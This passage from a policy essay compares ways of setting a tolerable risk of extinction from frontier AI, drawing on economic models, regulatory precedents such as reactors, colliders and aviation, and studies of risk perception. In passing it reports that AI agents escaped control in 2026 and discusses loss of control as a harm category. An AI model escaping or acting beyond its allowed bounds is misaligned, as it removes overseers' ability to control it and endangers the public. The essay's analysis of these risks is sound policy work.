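As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable, and eventually they should stop running the AI. At a risk of 1% a year, that happens when *v* reaches 10. How long this takes depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When risk aversion is 2, well-being approaches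 a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start at all at either level of risk aversion.

Jones also considers a single gamble when society adopts the AI. The cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U<sub>0</sub>/U<sub>AI</sub>

where U<sub>0</sub> is total future well-being without the AI and U<sub>AI</sub> is well-being with it, if everyone survives. Growiec and Prettner use much the same comparison, with AI raising growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, whereas Jones has it rise from 2% to 10%. The highest one-off risks worth taking are:

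| Risk aversion | Jones, faster growth | Jones, faster growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | | | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | |

One sentence in Growiec and Prettner's paper gives 0.0028% for their preferred case, but their table and discussion give 0.28%. At a risk aversion of 0.7, building the AI is worthwhile in their model at any risk short of certainty, because the possible gain is infinite for most of the discount rates they try.

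Britain's upper limit on individual risk adds up to about 0.75% over 75 years. That is lower than all of Jones's cutoffs in the table and nearly three times Growiec and Prettner's preferred cutoff.

### Why the economists disagree

The two models differ by a factor of more than 4,000 at a risk aversion of 2, mainly because they use different values for life. Jones bases this value on what Americans pay to avoid danger. Growiec and Prettner assume that life is worth nothing only when consumption falls to a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. Substituting only Jones's value into their calculation raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Their strict result therefore depends on an assumption few people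 would make about their own lives, although a regulator might have other reasons to be as strict.

If well-being has a ceiling, faster growth raises the tolerable probability of extinction only slightly, because people who are already comfortable gain too little from more wealth to justify much risk of dying. Even if AI made consumption infinite at once, Jones's cutoff at a risk aversion of 2 would rise only from 4.9% to 7.1%. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, increasing growth from 30% to 40% raises the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.30%.

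Longer lives raise the tolerable probability of extinction much more than greater wealth does, because they offset the risk of death directly. If AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cutoff at a risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. The argument for leniency is therefore stronger when it relies more on medicine than on wealth.

Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the cutoff. In Jones's calculations, with a risk aversion of 3 and an AI that makes consumption infinite, the extra weight lowers the cutoff from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't extend life, because extinction is then a greater loss. If AI halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the cutoff from about 27% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. However, few people would accept a 90% chance that those generations never exist.

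In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gets an even higher figure by counting only people alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent AI would let them live for 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and wrote in an online discussion of the paper that the approach is not one to endorse all things considered.

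### What the economic models leave out

Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this could lower the cutoffs. The models therefore share the main weakness of individual limits, even when they include future generations.

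They also assume a single planner who decides for everyone. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and should be willing to take larger risks than rich people, so no single cutoff would suit both. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and company executives, whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. HSE's upper limit protects people when someone else decides for them, because it normally applies however large the benefits to others.

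Most importantly, the cutoffs compare accepting the risk now with never accepting it. Accepting a 29% risk might be better than giving up AI forever but much worse than waiting until the risk is 5%. Jones notes that delay may be best while safety can still improve. When Bostrom's model allows for progress on safety, the best delay is often a few years, or longer if the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk starts low, the best choice in the model is usually to launch immediately.

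The same methods can show how much to spend on making AI safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Allowing for doubts about whether the spending would work, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. A 1% risk is well below most of the cutoffs in Jones's earlier model, so a society could be right to accept that risk and still be spending too little to reduce it.

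## How to choose a precedent for AI

A frontier model is software, but people also use it as a medical adviser, a programmer, a component of other products and sometimes a weapon. A regulator who classed it with medicines would ask whether it does its users more good than harm. One who classed it with nuclear plants would cap the danger to bystanders, and one who classed it with spreadsheets would hardly limit it. The choice can change the tolerable probability of extinction by a factor of millions. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and an insurer can't determine from the rates alone which group to use.

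Choosing an industry still leaves open which part of its history to use as the precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They used different parts of its history, including the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, arms control treaties and the safety rules for power stations. The name used for AI also influences the choice of precedent. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such terms distort people's understanding of AI and misdirect policy. "Super intelligence" suggests a rival and "software" suggests something to patch, but neither name justifies a particular limit on risk.

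### Forecasting a risk and judging it

People use reference classes both to forecast the probability of a disaster and to judge how high a probability is acceptable, and a class that suits one purpose can be useless for the other.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects six classes of precedent that might help forecast what superhuman AI will do to humanity. For example, when a far more intelligent species appears, it causes about 7% of other species to die out, according to a weighted average of several estimates. For dangers such as asteroids and supernovae, the average chance of human extinction over fifty years is about 0.005%.

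Another class is earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None of them killed everyone, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard method for events that have never happened. After *n* such inventions, the method gives a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1) that the next one will kill everyone. A list of 81 inventions gives 0.6% and a list of 7 gives about 6%, so the forecast depends heavily on which inventions count as threatening. Across all the classes, the estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

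Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's reference class with a different one. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. For instance, people who rely on what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI.

The animals don't help us judge what risk is acceptable, because nobody ever set a tolerance for the extinction of the mammoth. Particle colliders are the opposite case, because the dispute about them was over what chance of killing everyone is small enough, while their physics has no bearing on whether an AI system will escape control.

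The two purposes are easy to confuse. Freitas-Groff's class of defective products includes the US standard for acceptable cancer risk alongside recall rates for cars and meat. That standard is a limit, so it doesn't show how often products cause cancer, just as a speed limit doesn't show how fast people drive. Advocates of leniency make the opposite mistake when they treat the number of road deaths as a limit.

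The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk. They are writing about forecasts, so even if they are right, a society can still use reactors or colliders as precedents for how much risk to allow.

### Six tests

A good precedent resembles AI in the respects that made its tolerance reasonable. For the risk of a catastrophe from frontier AI, six questions cover most of these:

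1. How many people could one failure kill, and do failures happen together? A limit for scattered accidents relies on losses averaging out, which they may not do if every copy of a model has the same fault.
2. Can anyone correct a mistake? Regulators can afford a looser limit if they can withdraw a product after the first deaths.
3. Who bears the risk, and who benefits? It is reasonable to accept more danger for a large benefit to oneself than for somebody else's profit.
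4. Did the people at risk agree to it? Consent can justify a risk that nobody would be entitled to impose.
5. Can anyone estimate the risk? A numerical limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system exceeds it, so the best precedents come from regulators who had the same difficulty.
6. Did somebody reason about the tolerance, or only inherit it? The reasons for a copied figure may not apply to the new hazard.

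In the first five columns below, "yes" means the hazard resembles catastrophic AI risk in that respect. In the last column, it means the people who set the tolerance gave reasons for it.

| Precedent | Large, correlated harm | Hard to correct | Similar split of risk and benefit | No consent | Hard to estimate | Reasoned tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
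| Airliners | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Chemicals in the air | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Medicines | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Self-driving cars | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Colliders | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the six precedents passes every test. Colliders come closest, but neither Brookhaven nor CERN set an official risk tolerance, so there is no figure to apply to AI. Their benefits also match AI's only partly, because a collider mainly produces knowledge, while AI might cure diseases. Aviation, one of the most quoted precedents, does worst because passengers choose to fly and get the benefit, and regulators can count the crashes and ground the fleet.

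Some of these scores are debatable, and adding them up would be a mistake. A tolerance that depends on withdrawing the product after the first deaths is not a suitable precedent for extinction risk, however well it scores on the other criteria.

A mismatch between a precedent and AI matters less when it is clear whether the limit for AI should be stricter or looser. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. Astronauts volunteer, so the limit for people who haven't volunteered should be stricter. An AI project with a 5% chance of killing everyone would carry more than 13 times the risk allowed even for astronauts. The limit for nuclear power is harder to adjust, because AI could do far more harm than a reactor, which supports a stricter limit, and also far more good, which supports a looser one.

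### Is AI too new?

At a session at the Paris AI summit, some experts objected that frontier AI was too new for thresholds like those of nuclear power, and others replied that nuclear power had once been new too. That reply doesn't address two other objections in the OECD's account of the session, that there is little data on past AI incidents and that the technology is general-purpose.

The lack of data is a harder problem for AI than it was for nuclear power, whose engineers could study individual parts. AI developers grow a model by optimisation, as Touzet and colleagues point out, rather than assembling it from designed parts, so they have no blueprint from which to calculate a failure rate.

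Unlike AI, nuclear power was not general-purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) draws the same contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. It adds that private companies play a much larger part in AI, and that AI's risks emerge from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure.

Koessler and colleagues have a better reply to the objection that AI models, like electricity, are so general that nobody could foresee their consequences or hold the supplier responsible for them. Courts already deal with this problem, because in tort and criminal law causing a harm isn't enough to make someone liable. Regulators can similarly specify which harms a limit covers. Koessler and colleagues think limits on AI developers are most justified where a single event could do great harm and there is no company further down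 the supply chain to hold accountable.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison differently, arguing that researchers use it to borrow concepts, learn from failures and make ambitious proposals thinkable, and that these uses don't require the two technologies to be much alike. But this defence doesn't extend to numerical risk limits, because Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and applying a reactor's limit to AI is a direct transfer.

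### Electricity, the internet and "normal technology"

Some writers would rather compare AI with electricity. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) asks readers to imagine a Department of Electricity, founded in 1900, trying to write one code for houses, aeroplanes and toasters. Governments instead regulated wiring through building codes and toasters through product safety rules. The article contrasts this with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw every use of atomic energy from 1946. Many analysts blame the commission and its successor for slowing reactor construction.

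The article doesn't recommend leaving AI alone. Its example of too little regulation is the early internet, when Congress gave online commerce special tax treatment and many officials let Uber ignore taxi licensing laws because it was supposedly a tech company.

If electricity is the right precedent, nobody needs to decide how much risk to tolerate from AI in general. A diagnostic system would have to meet the standard for medical devices, and a factory robot the standard for machinery. This works well for harms specific to one use. But the damage from a faulty appliance is usually limited to one house, and electricity doesn't give a single customer the means to kill millions of strangers, as AI might. The article sets aside fears of hostile superintelligence as closer to science fiction than science, so its precedent suits only people who already think the risk of extinction is negligible.

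Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this kind of precedent. They call AI a "normal" technology, by which they mean that governments should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, including electricity and the internet. In their view the risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They want governments to invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals secure their computers, and they oppose restricting who may have powerful models.

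Narayanan and Kapoor add further precedents in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The first draft of a 1995 Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The US government also tried to restrict encryption, which later made online banking possible. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and because they were freely available, they became a core part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

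They were answering Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They say Thompson largely accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI is abnormal because even its developers don't know what risks will emerge. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) similarly calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer matter.

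The internet and encryption are good precedents for harms that occur as separate incidents spread over time, because people could adapt between attacks. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 give some support to each side. Developers could learn from them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but the harm came from systems that nobody had meant to release.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. But astronomers still considered a 2% chance worth their attention. Measuring the asteroid also didn't increase the risk, whereas AI researchers may have to build more capable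 systems to find out how dangerous they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, don't propose a limit on risk either, and they distrust probability estimates. Their precedents are therefore mainly about where governments should intervene, not how much risk they should accept.

### Motivated choice

Advocates tend to pick precedents that suit them. The essay on reliability engineering comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, though the author expresses only personal views. The author used to assess risks for ExxonMobil and compares AI with an oil refinery, where the largest routinely accepted risk is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. The essay also uses NASA's limit and Compton's three in a million, but not cancer drugs that kill 4% of patients. The author does warn that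 the essay compares the total risk from a whole field with yearly risks from single projects, and that it leaves out AI's benefits.

People who favour leniency are just as selective when they cite electricity and road deaths but not colliders. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI technologists of invoking the nuclear age to describe AI's dangers while discarding nuclear safety thresholds.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong post, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including the post's author, want it to be true. That may be right, but it doesn't make the essay wrong, and people who have spent years predicting a catastrophe can also become attached to their prediction.

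A better check is to imagine that the precedent allowed a different level of risk. Someone who says AI should follow aviation because both are complex technologies should still say so if regulators allowed a catastrophic failure every thousand flight hours. If they would switch to nuclear power, they chose aviation because of the level of risk it allows.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to agree on the tests before anyone looks at the numbers. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues recommend setting risk thresholds in advance because companies have a strong incentive to decide afterwards that whatever risk they took was acceptable. Agreeing on the tests won't help much, though, if nobody checks the company's own estimate of the risk.

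People who propose a tolerance should also report the range of figures from precedents that fit about as well. Someone who recommends 1 in a million, for example, could list the strictest and loosest of these figures and explain why they rejected them. Sometimes the choice of precedent won't matter, because the risk exceeds every figure in the range.

Regulators can also choose a separate precedent for each type of harm. Participants in the Paris session warned against applying one standard to every risk when the evidence differs, since cybercrime is well established and the dangers of autonomous AI are newer. However, Koessler and colleagues like risk thresholds partly because a common unit, such as expected deaths, helps companies divide their safety spending consistently. With separate precedents, a regulator might spend far more to prevent a death from one cause than from another, and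 any such difference should have a reason, such as consent or reversibility. The risks allowed under each limit also add up, so the more types of harm a regulator distinguishes, the stricter each limit must be to keep the total risk acceptable.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with its rival may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That is a danger for forecasts, because the two sides disagree about what causes what. It is less of a problem when deciding how much risk to tolerate, because a government can be lenient about correctable harms and strict about irreversible ones without knowing which side is right.

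### An example: cybercrime and loss of control

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Criminals could use it to break into computers, and it might escape human control.

Cybercrime existed before AI, so there are records of it, and most victims recover. It resembles road accidents in those respects, so self-driving cars are a sensible precedent. The regulator would compare the harm with and without the new model. Koessler and colleagues also prefer this measure, called marginal risk, where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that regulators measure the increase in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

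Suppose cybercrime costs a country $10 billion a year. If a new model would help criminals steal another $300 million but help defenders prevent $500 million of losses, total losses would fall by $200 million, and the regulator could allow the release. The regulator should still check that hospitals aren't losing while banks gain, and should measure later models against the same $10 billion baseline.

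Loss of control has no such baseline, and there might be no second chance, so the regulator should consider the total risk. Colliders are the closest precedent but have no official limit, so the regulator also needs other figures. One is the American nuclear objective of 1 in 2 million a year, which also protects people who never agreed to the risk. A stricter one comes from Adrian Kent's guess that most people would accept at most ten expected deaths from a physics experiment. If the same limit applied to each year of running the model, the acceptable chance of killing all 8 billion people would be at most 1 in 800 million a year.

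If the company's best estimate is 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk is 2,000 times even the looser figure, and the regulator doesn't need to decide where in the range to set the limit. People who expect great benefits from AI could argue for a looser limit, but they would also have to explain why those benefits couldn't wait for a safer model. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million, it falls inside the range, but nobody should trust an estimate that small. The regulator would then have to rely on other methods, such as independent review and aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

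Swapping the precedents would give bad results. A regulator that applied the collider standard to cybercrime might forbid a model that reduces cybercrime overall, and one that applied the car standard to loss of control would wait for accident data.

Some harms fit more than one category. An attack that cut off electricity across a continent would count as cybercrime, but it could also kill a great many people at once. An AI agent that escaped and stole a small sum might do no lasting damage. The regulator should therefore judge a harm by how large and how reversible it is, and set a much stricter limit for the blackout than for the theft.

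## Does inconsistent regulation leave AI without a standard?

People who borrow a risk tolerance from another industry usually assume that society finds the risks it lives with acceptable. Chauncey Starr turned this assumption into a method in 1969, twelve years before he proposed limits for reactors. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he argued that society had used trial, error and correction to balance the benefits of technology against the deaths it causes. If that is true, an analyst can work out the acceptable balance from accident statistics.

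### Starr's method

Starr estimated the risk of death from several activities and their benefit in dollars, then plotted one against the other. Risks that people choose went on one curve and risks that others impose on them went on another. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote three findings:

- The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
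- Acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit.
- People seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

These findings have opposite implications for AI. Hardly anyone chooses to be exposed to an AI catastrophe, so the stricter curve would apply. But under the cube rule, a technology with ten times the benefit may carry 1,000 times the risk, so people who expect enormous benefits from AI could use the rule to justify tolerating much more risk.

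Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data and found little support for the cube rule. Part of Starr's evidence was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but most of a miner's wage pays for the work itself. After Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work, risk rose in simple proportion to the extra pay. For Starr's other activities, risk best fit benefit raised to the power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about 6 for involuntary ones. Depending on which result we use, ten times the benefit would justify 10, 63 or about a million times the risk.

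The involuntary curve also had only four points. Starr had no measure of benefit for one of them, natural hazards, and many people would call another, motor vehicles, a voluntary risk. That leaves only aviation and electric power. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave $100. They noted that people who cited Starr's results often left out the proper warnings he had attached to them.

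### What existing risks reveal

The main problem, which better data would not solve, is that people may live with a risk without approving of it. Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and two colleagues examined methods of this kind for the NRC in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980). Their general criticism of Starr's approach was that existing risks also reflect history, ignorance and power. Workers breathed asbestos for years before anyone told them what it did, and a family living beside a chemical plant may be unable to afford to move.

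Statistics can't show which of these explanations is right. Starr observed that Americans used cars more as driving became safer, until the risk was close to that of disease, and thought this probably showed a true judgement by society. Otway and Cohen pointed out that while car use grew about sevenfold, disposable incomes grew about fourfold. Perhaps more people drove simply because more of them could afford a car.

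Other researchers asked people directly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that people tend to consider the current risks of most activities too high. The surveys support Starr's claim that people will tolerate more risk for a large benefit. But people cared about more than whether a risk was voluntary. They also cared about how familiar and controllable it was, whether it was fairly shared and whether it could cause a catastrophe.

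Surveys are imperfect evidence too, because people can tell a researcher they want less risk without giving anything up. They still undermine the inference from road deaths to a tolerance for AI risk, because many people who drive every day would like the roads to be safer. Society also can't use trial and error to find an acceptable risk of extinction, whatever that method shows about cars.

### Two hazards and one budget

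Differences between limits might still show that regulators are incoherent, but there can be a good reason for them. Suppose a government has $140 million a year to spend on dangerous level crossings and contaminated wells. Each hazard threatens a different million people and would kill 100 of them a year if the government did nothing. Preventing deaths gets more expensive as the easy measures run out:

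| Deaths prevented each year | Cost of each, level crossings | Cost of each, wells |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 20th | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| 21st to 40th | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| 41st to 60th | $1 million | $4 million |
| 61st to 80th | $2 million | $8 million |
| 81st to 100th | $4 million | $16 million |

The government saves the most lives by always paying for the cheapest remaining measure. It then prevents 80 deaths at crossings and 40 from wells, and the last death prevented costs $2 million in both places. If costs rise smoothly, the general rule is

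D<sub>c</sub>′(x) = D<sub>w</sub>′(y)

where D<sub>c</sub>(x) and D<sub>w</sub>(y) are the yearly deaths that remain after spending x on crossings and y on wells. At the best split, another dollar prevents the same number of deaths in either place.

The remaining risk is 1 in 50,000 a year at the crossings and about 1 in 17,000 from the wells, so a critic could accuse the government of tolerating three times as much risk from water as from trains. Making the risks equal would lead to 16 more deaths a year, because the same $140 million would prevent 52 deaths from each hazard, or 104 in total instead of 120.

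The government might still decide that it is unfair to leave anyone with a risk above 1 in 20,000. Meeting that limit would cost $40 million and prevent ten more deaths from wells. The same money would prevent 20 deaths at crossings. Some people would accept ten additional deaths overall for the sake of fairness and others wouldn't, and neither group is being inconsistent.

Unequal costs per death prevented are more suspicious than unequal risks. If the last death prevented cost $8 million at the wells and $1 million at the crossings, moving $8 million from the wells to the crossings would prevent eight deaths and allow one. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) cites a well-known study of 500 life-saving measures in which the median cost of saving one year of life was $23,000 for the FAA, $88,000 for OSHA and several million dollars for the EPA. Moving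 the money to cheaper measures could supposedly have saved 60,000 more lives a year.

These medians describe typical measures, not the last and most expensive one, so they don't prove that money was misallocated. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling also objected that such figures depend on disputed choices, such as how much to discount future lives, and that people may reasonably pay more to prevent involuntary risks. *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), by Sunstein, Kahneman and others, agrees with another critic, Cary Coglianese, that a sensible government wouldn't spend the same amount per life in every programme, but doubts that good reasons explain most of the differences.

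### Sensible apart, incoherent together

The same researchers offer an explanation of how sensible people produce a pattern that none of them would choose. They gave legal cases to 1,035 jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas. In one case, a child needed hospital treatment after a childproof safety cap failed. In another, a company sold repainted cars as new. Each person judged one case alone and then the other in comparison with it.

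Across three pairs of cases, the median punitive award for a physical injury was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial loss. Awards for the financial losses did not change significantly. The researchers think that people judging a single case compare it with others of its kind, just as they call an eagle large because they compare it with other birds. A bad case of fraud seems outrageous compared with other frauds, and people don't consider whether fraud is as bad as injuring a child.

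Government penalties show a similar pattern. In 2001 the maximum fine was $7,000 for a serious violation of workplace safety rules and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. Each agency's fines made sense on their own, because worse offences carried higher penalties. Coglianese replied that maximum fines aren't the whole punishment, because states may add their own penalties and agencies may enforce some laws more often than others. Sunstein and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone considered those factors when setting the fines.

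They also found that people struggle to turn a moral judgement into a number. Mock juries considering the same case sometimes chose awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more. Regulators may have similar trouble deciding whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, although participants in the experiments were setting punishments, not limits on risk.

If the findings carry over, comparing AI with aircraft can improve people's judgement. A software engineer might think a 1% risk modest for an experimental program but outrageous for an airliner. However, the researchers advise against simply showing juries a few cases from other categories, because whoever chose the cases could push awards up or down. Advocates can likewise influence how much AI risk people accept by choosing a precedent that gives the answer they want.

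### Which side should move?

Finding an inconsistency doesn't show how to correct it. Congress could have raised the fine for endangering workers or lowered the one for importing birds. At the time, American drug law set the same five-year minimum sentence for 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder. Many people concluded that the penalties for crack were too severe, but harsher penalties for powder would have removed the inconsistency just as well. To choose between the two changes, people needed a view about what each offence deserved.

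Likewise, someone who thinks society is strict about AI and lenient about cars could loosen the limits on AI, make roads safer or do some of both. In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue that society overreacts to some risks, including hard-to-estimate risks from frontier technologies, and does too little about cars and diet. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer acknowledges that most premature deaths don't happen in collective disasters, but questions whether taking special care over disasters is a mistake.

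In the Texas experiment, people corrected the inconsistency mainly by punishing the graver harm more severely. This slightly supports responding to the Boeing comparison by tightening limits on AI. But the result may partly come from how people make comparisons, since they tend to see a bigger difference when they compare the graver harm with the lesser one than the other way round.

### The no-standard argument

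The sceptic argues that limits which conflict for no good reason can't justify another limit. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (1981), Cole and Withey already doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk.

The argument is right that existing regulation can't supply one correct figure for AI, but it doesn't follow that AI has no defensible standard. Differences in cost, benefit and consent explain many of the conflicts between regulations, but they can hardly explain all of a 100,000-fold gap between limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people.

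Safety precedents that disagree about how much risk to tolerate can still all rule out the same risk. If three witnesses put a car's speed at 60, 75 and 90 miles an hour, at least two of them are wrong, but if the limit was 30, the driver was speeding by all three accounts. The loosest of the converted precedents, based on road deaths, allows a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 6,700. A risk of 1 in 100 a year is therefore too high by every one of them, even if none sets the right limit.

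The sceptic can reply that many regulators copied their limits from one another, so the limits aren't independent evidence. Even regulators who did their own reasoning often started from existing death rates. The NRC used the rate of fatal accidents in the United States, HSE used the risks of dangerous jobs, and aviation regulators used the crash record. If existing risks don't show what people accept, limits derived from them don't either.

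This is a good reason to doubt that 1 in a million is the right tolerance. It is a weaker objection to treating 1 in 6,700 as a ceiling, because the surveys suggest that existing risks are higher than people would like. If the true tolerance is below the road toll, any risk above the road toll is too high. The main exception is a technology with extraordinary benefits, for which people might accept more risk. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore reject the ceiling, but they would be relying on a forecast of AI's benefits rather than on regulators' inconsistency.

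A sceptic could also cite the risk of nuclear war, which is missing from the list of precedents. Governments have lived with that risk for decades, and many analysts put it well above 1 in 6,700 a year. But no regulator ever approved it, and governments may have tolerated it only because they couldn't find a safe way to disarm. The precedent shows that rival states can fail to prevent such a risk, which is a reason to worry about AI as well.

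Koessler and colleagues point out that a numerical limit is only one way to define acceptable risk. A regulator can also require a company to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) or to use the best available technology. Both rules work even when regulators disagree about how much risk to allow.

ALARP can also lead to the same decision despite large errors in the estimates. Suppose a $50 million safeguard is estimated to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in a million. That would prevent 8,000 expected deaths at a cost of $6,250 each. If the true reduction were 100 times smaller, the cost would be $625,000 per death prevented. That is far below the $10 million at which American agencies value a life, so the developer should still pay for the safeguard.

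The strongest rejoinder is that these duties don't set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. If a developer had taken every practicable precaution and still had a 5% chance of killing everyone, it would have done all that ALARP requires. Requiring the best available technology might be just as inadequate. An AI regulator would therefore also need an upper limit on risk like HSE's, and could start with one looser than any of the precedents and tighten it later.

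Governments could also ignore the precedents and set a tolerance for AI risk based on what safety is worth to the people affected. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* illustrates this approach with a hypothetical agency that tells every household how a programme would affect its safety. Each household then states the most it would pay for the programme, and the total is the programme's benefit.

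People's answers are inconsistent too. The Texas experiment also asked people what they would pay for public causes, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers or protecting coral reefs. They offered more for human health when they compared it with an environmental cause than when they considered it alone. Economists who calculated a tolerable risk of extinction from AI got results from 0.001% to more than 50%. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) blames such problems on biased users, not on the method. But even unbiased users have to choose a value for life and decide how much future people count.

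Public deliberation would at least make those choices visible. Levy and Perl want the public authority they propose to acknowledge openly that choosing a failure rate is a moral decision. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide which to accept.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest "coherence commissions" that would collect the penalties set by different agencies, publish them and correct the worst anomalies. A similar body could convert existing safety limits into common units before legislators choose a limit for AI. Sunstein and colleagues warn that interest groups might influence a commission, and AI companies would have plenty of money to try. A national commission would also be deciding for billions of people who have no vote in that country. This objection is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to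 a decision by a company.

If governments don't choose how much AI risk to allow, developers will, because they accept some risk each time they release a model, whether or not anyone has set a tolerance. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon.

The sceptic can accept all this and still object that the need for a decision doesn't make a borrowed number correct. An official number could even do harm, because a company whose estimate fell just below the limit could present a dangerous model as approved, and the industry might resist tightening the limit later. Governments could reduce this danger by making the first limit temporary, much as the NRC tried out its safety goals for two years before adopting them. But the sceptic is right that this reply only shows who should choose the tolerance and leaves open what it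 should be.

### What remains of strictness and leniency

How much risk to tolerate depends on the benefits and costs as well as the severity of the harm. A government can sensibly leave people with a higher risk from wells than from trains because wells are more expensive to fix, and a dying patient can sensibly take a dangerous drug. The argument for strictness therefore relied on too strong a premise, that severity alone decides how much risk to tolerate.

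A weaker version of the consistency argument still holds. A society that will pay $10 million to prevent one death should be willing to pay at least as much per expected death prevented to lower the chance of 8 billion deaths. It may be willing to pay more, because extinction would also prevent future lives.

The argument for leniency assumed that society accepts the death tolls it lives with, which the surveys and the history of asbestos make hard to believe. Advocates of leniency can still object that a rule costs far more per death prevented than safety measures elsewhere. If a $1 billion rule for medical chatbots would prevent ten deaths, each would cost $100 million to prevent, and the government could probably save many more people by spending the money on road safety.

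The same test applies to a rule meant to prevent extinction. Suppose it costs $1 billion:

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125,000 |
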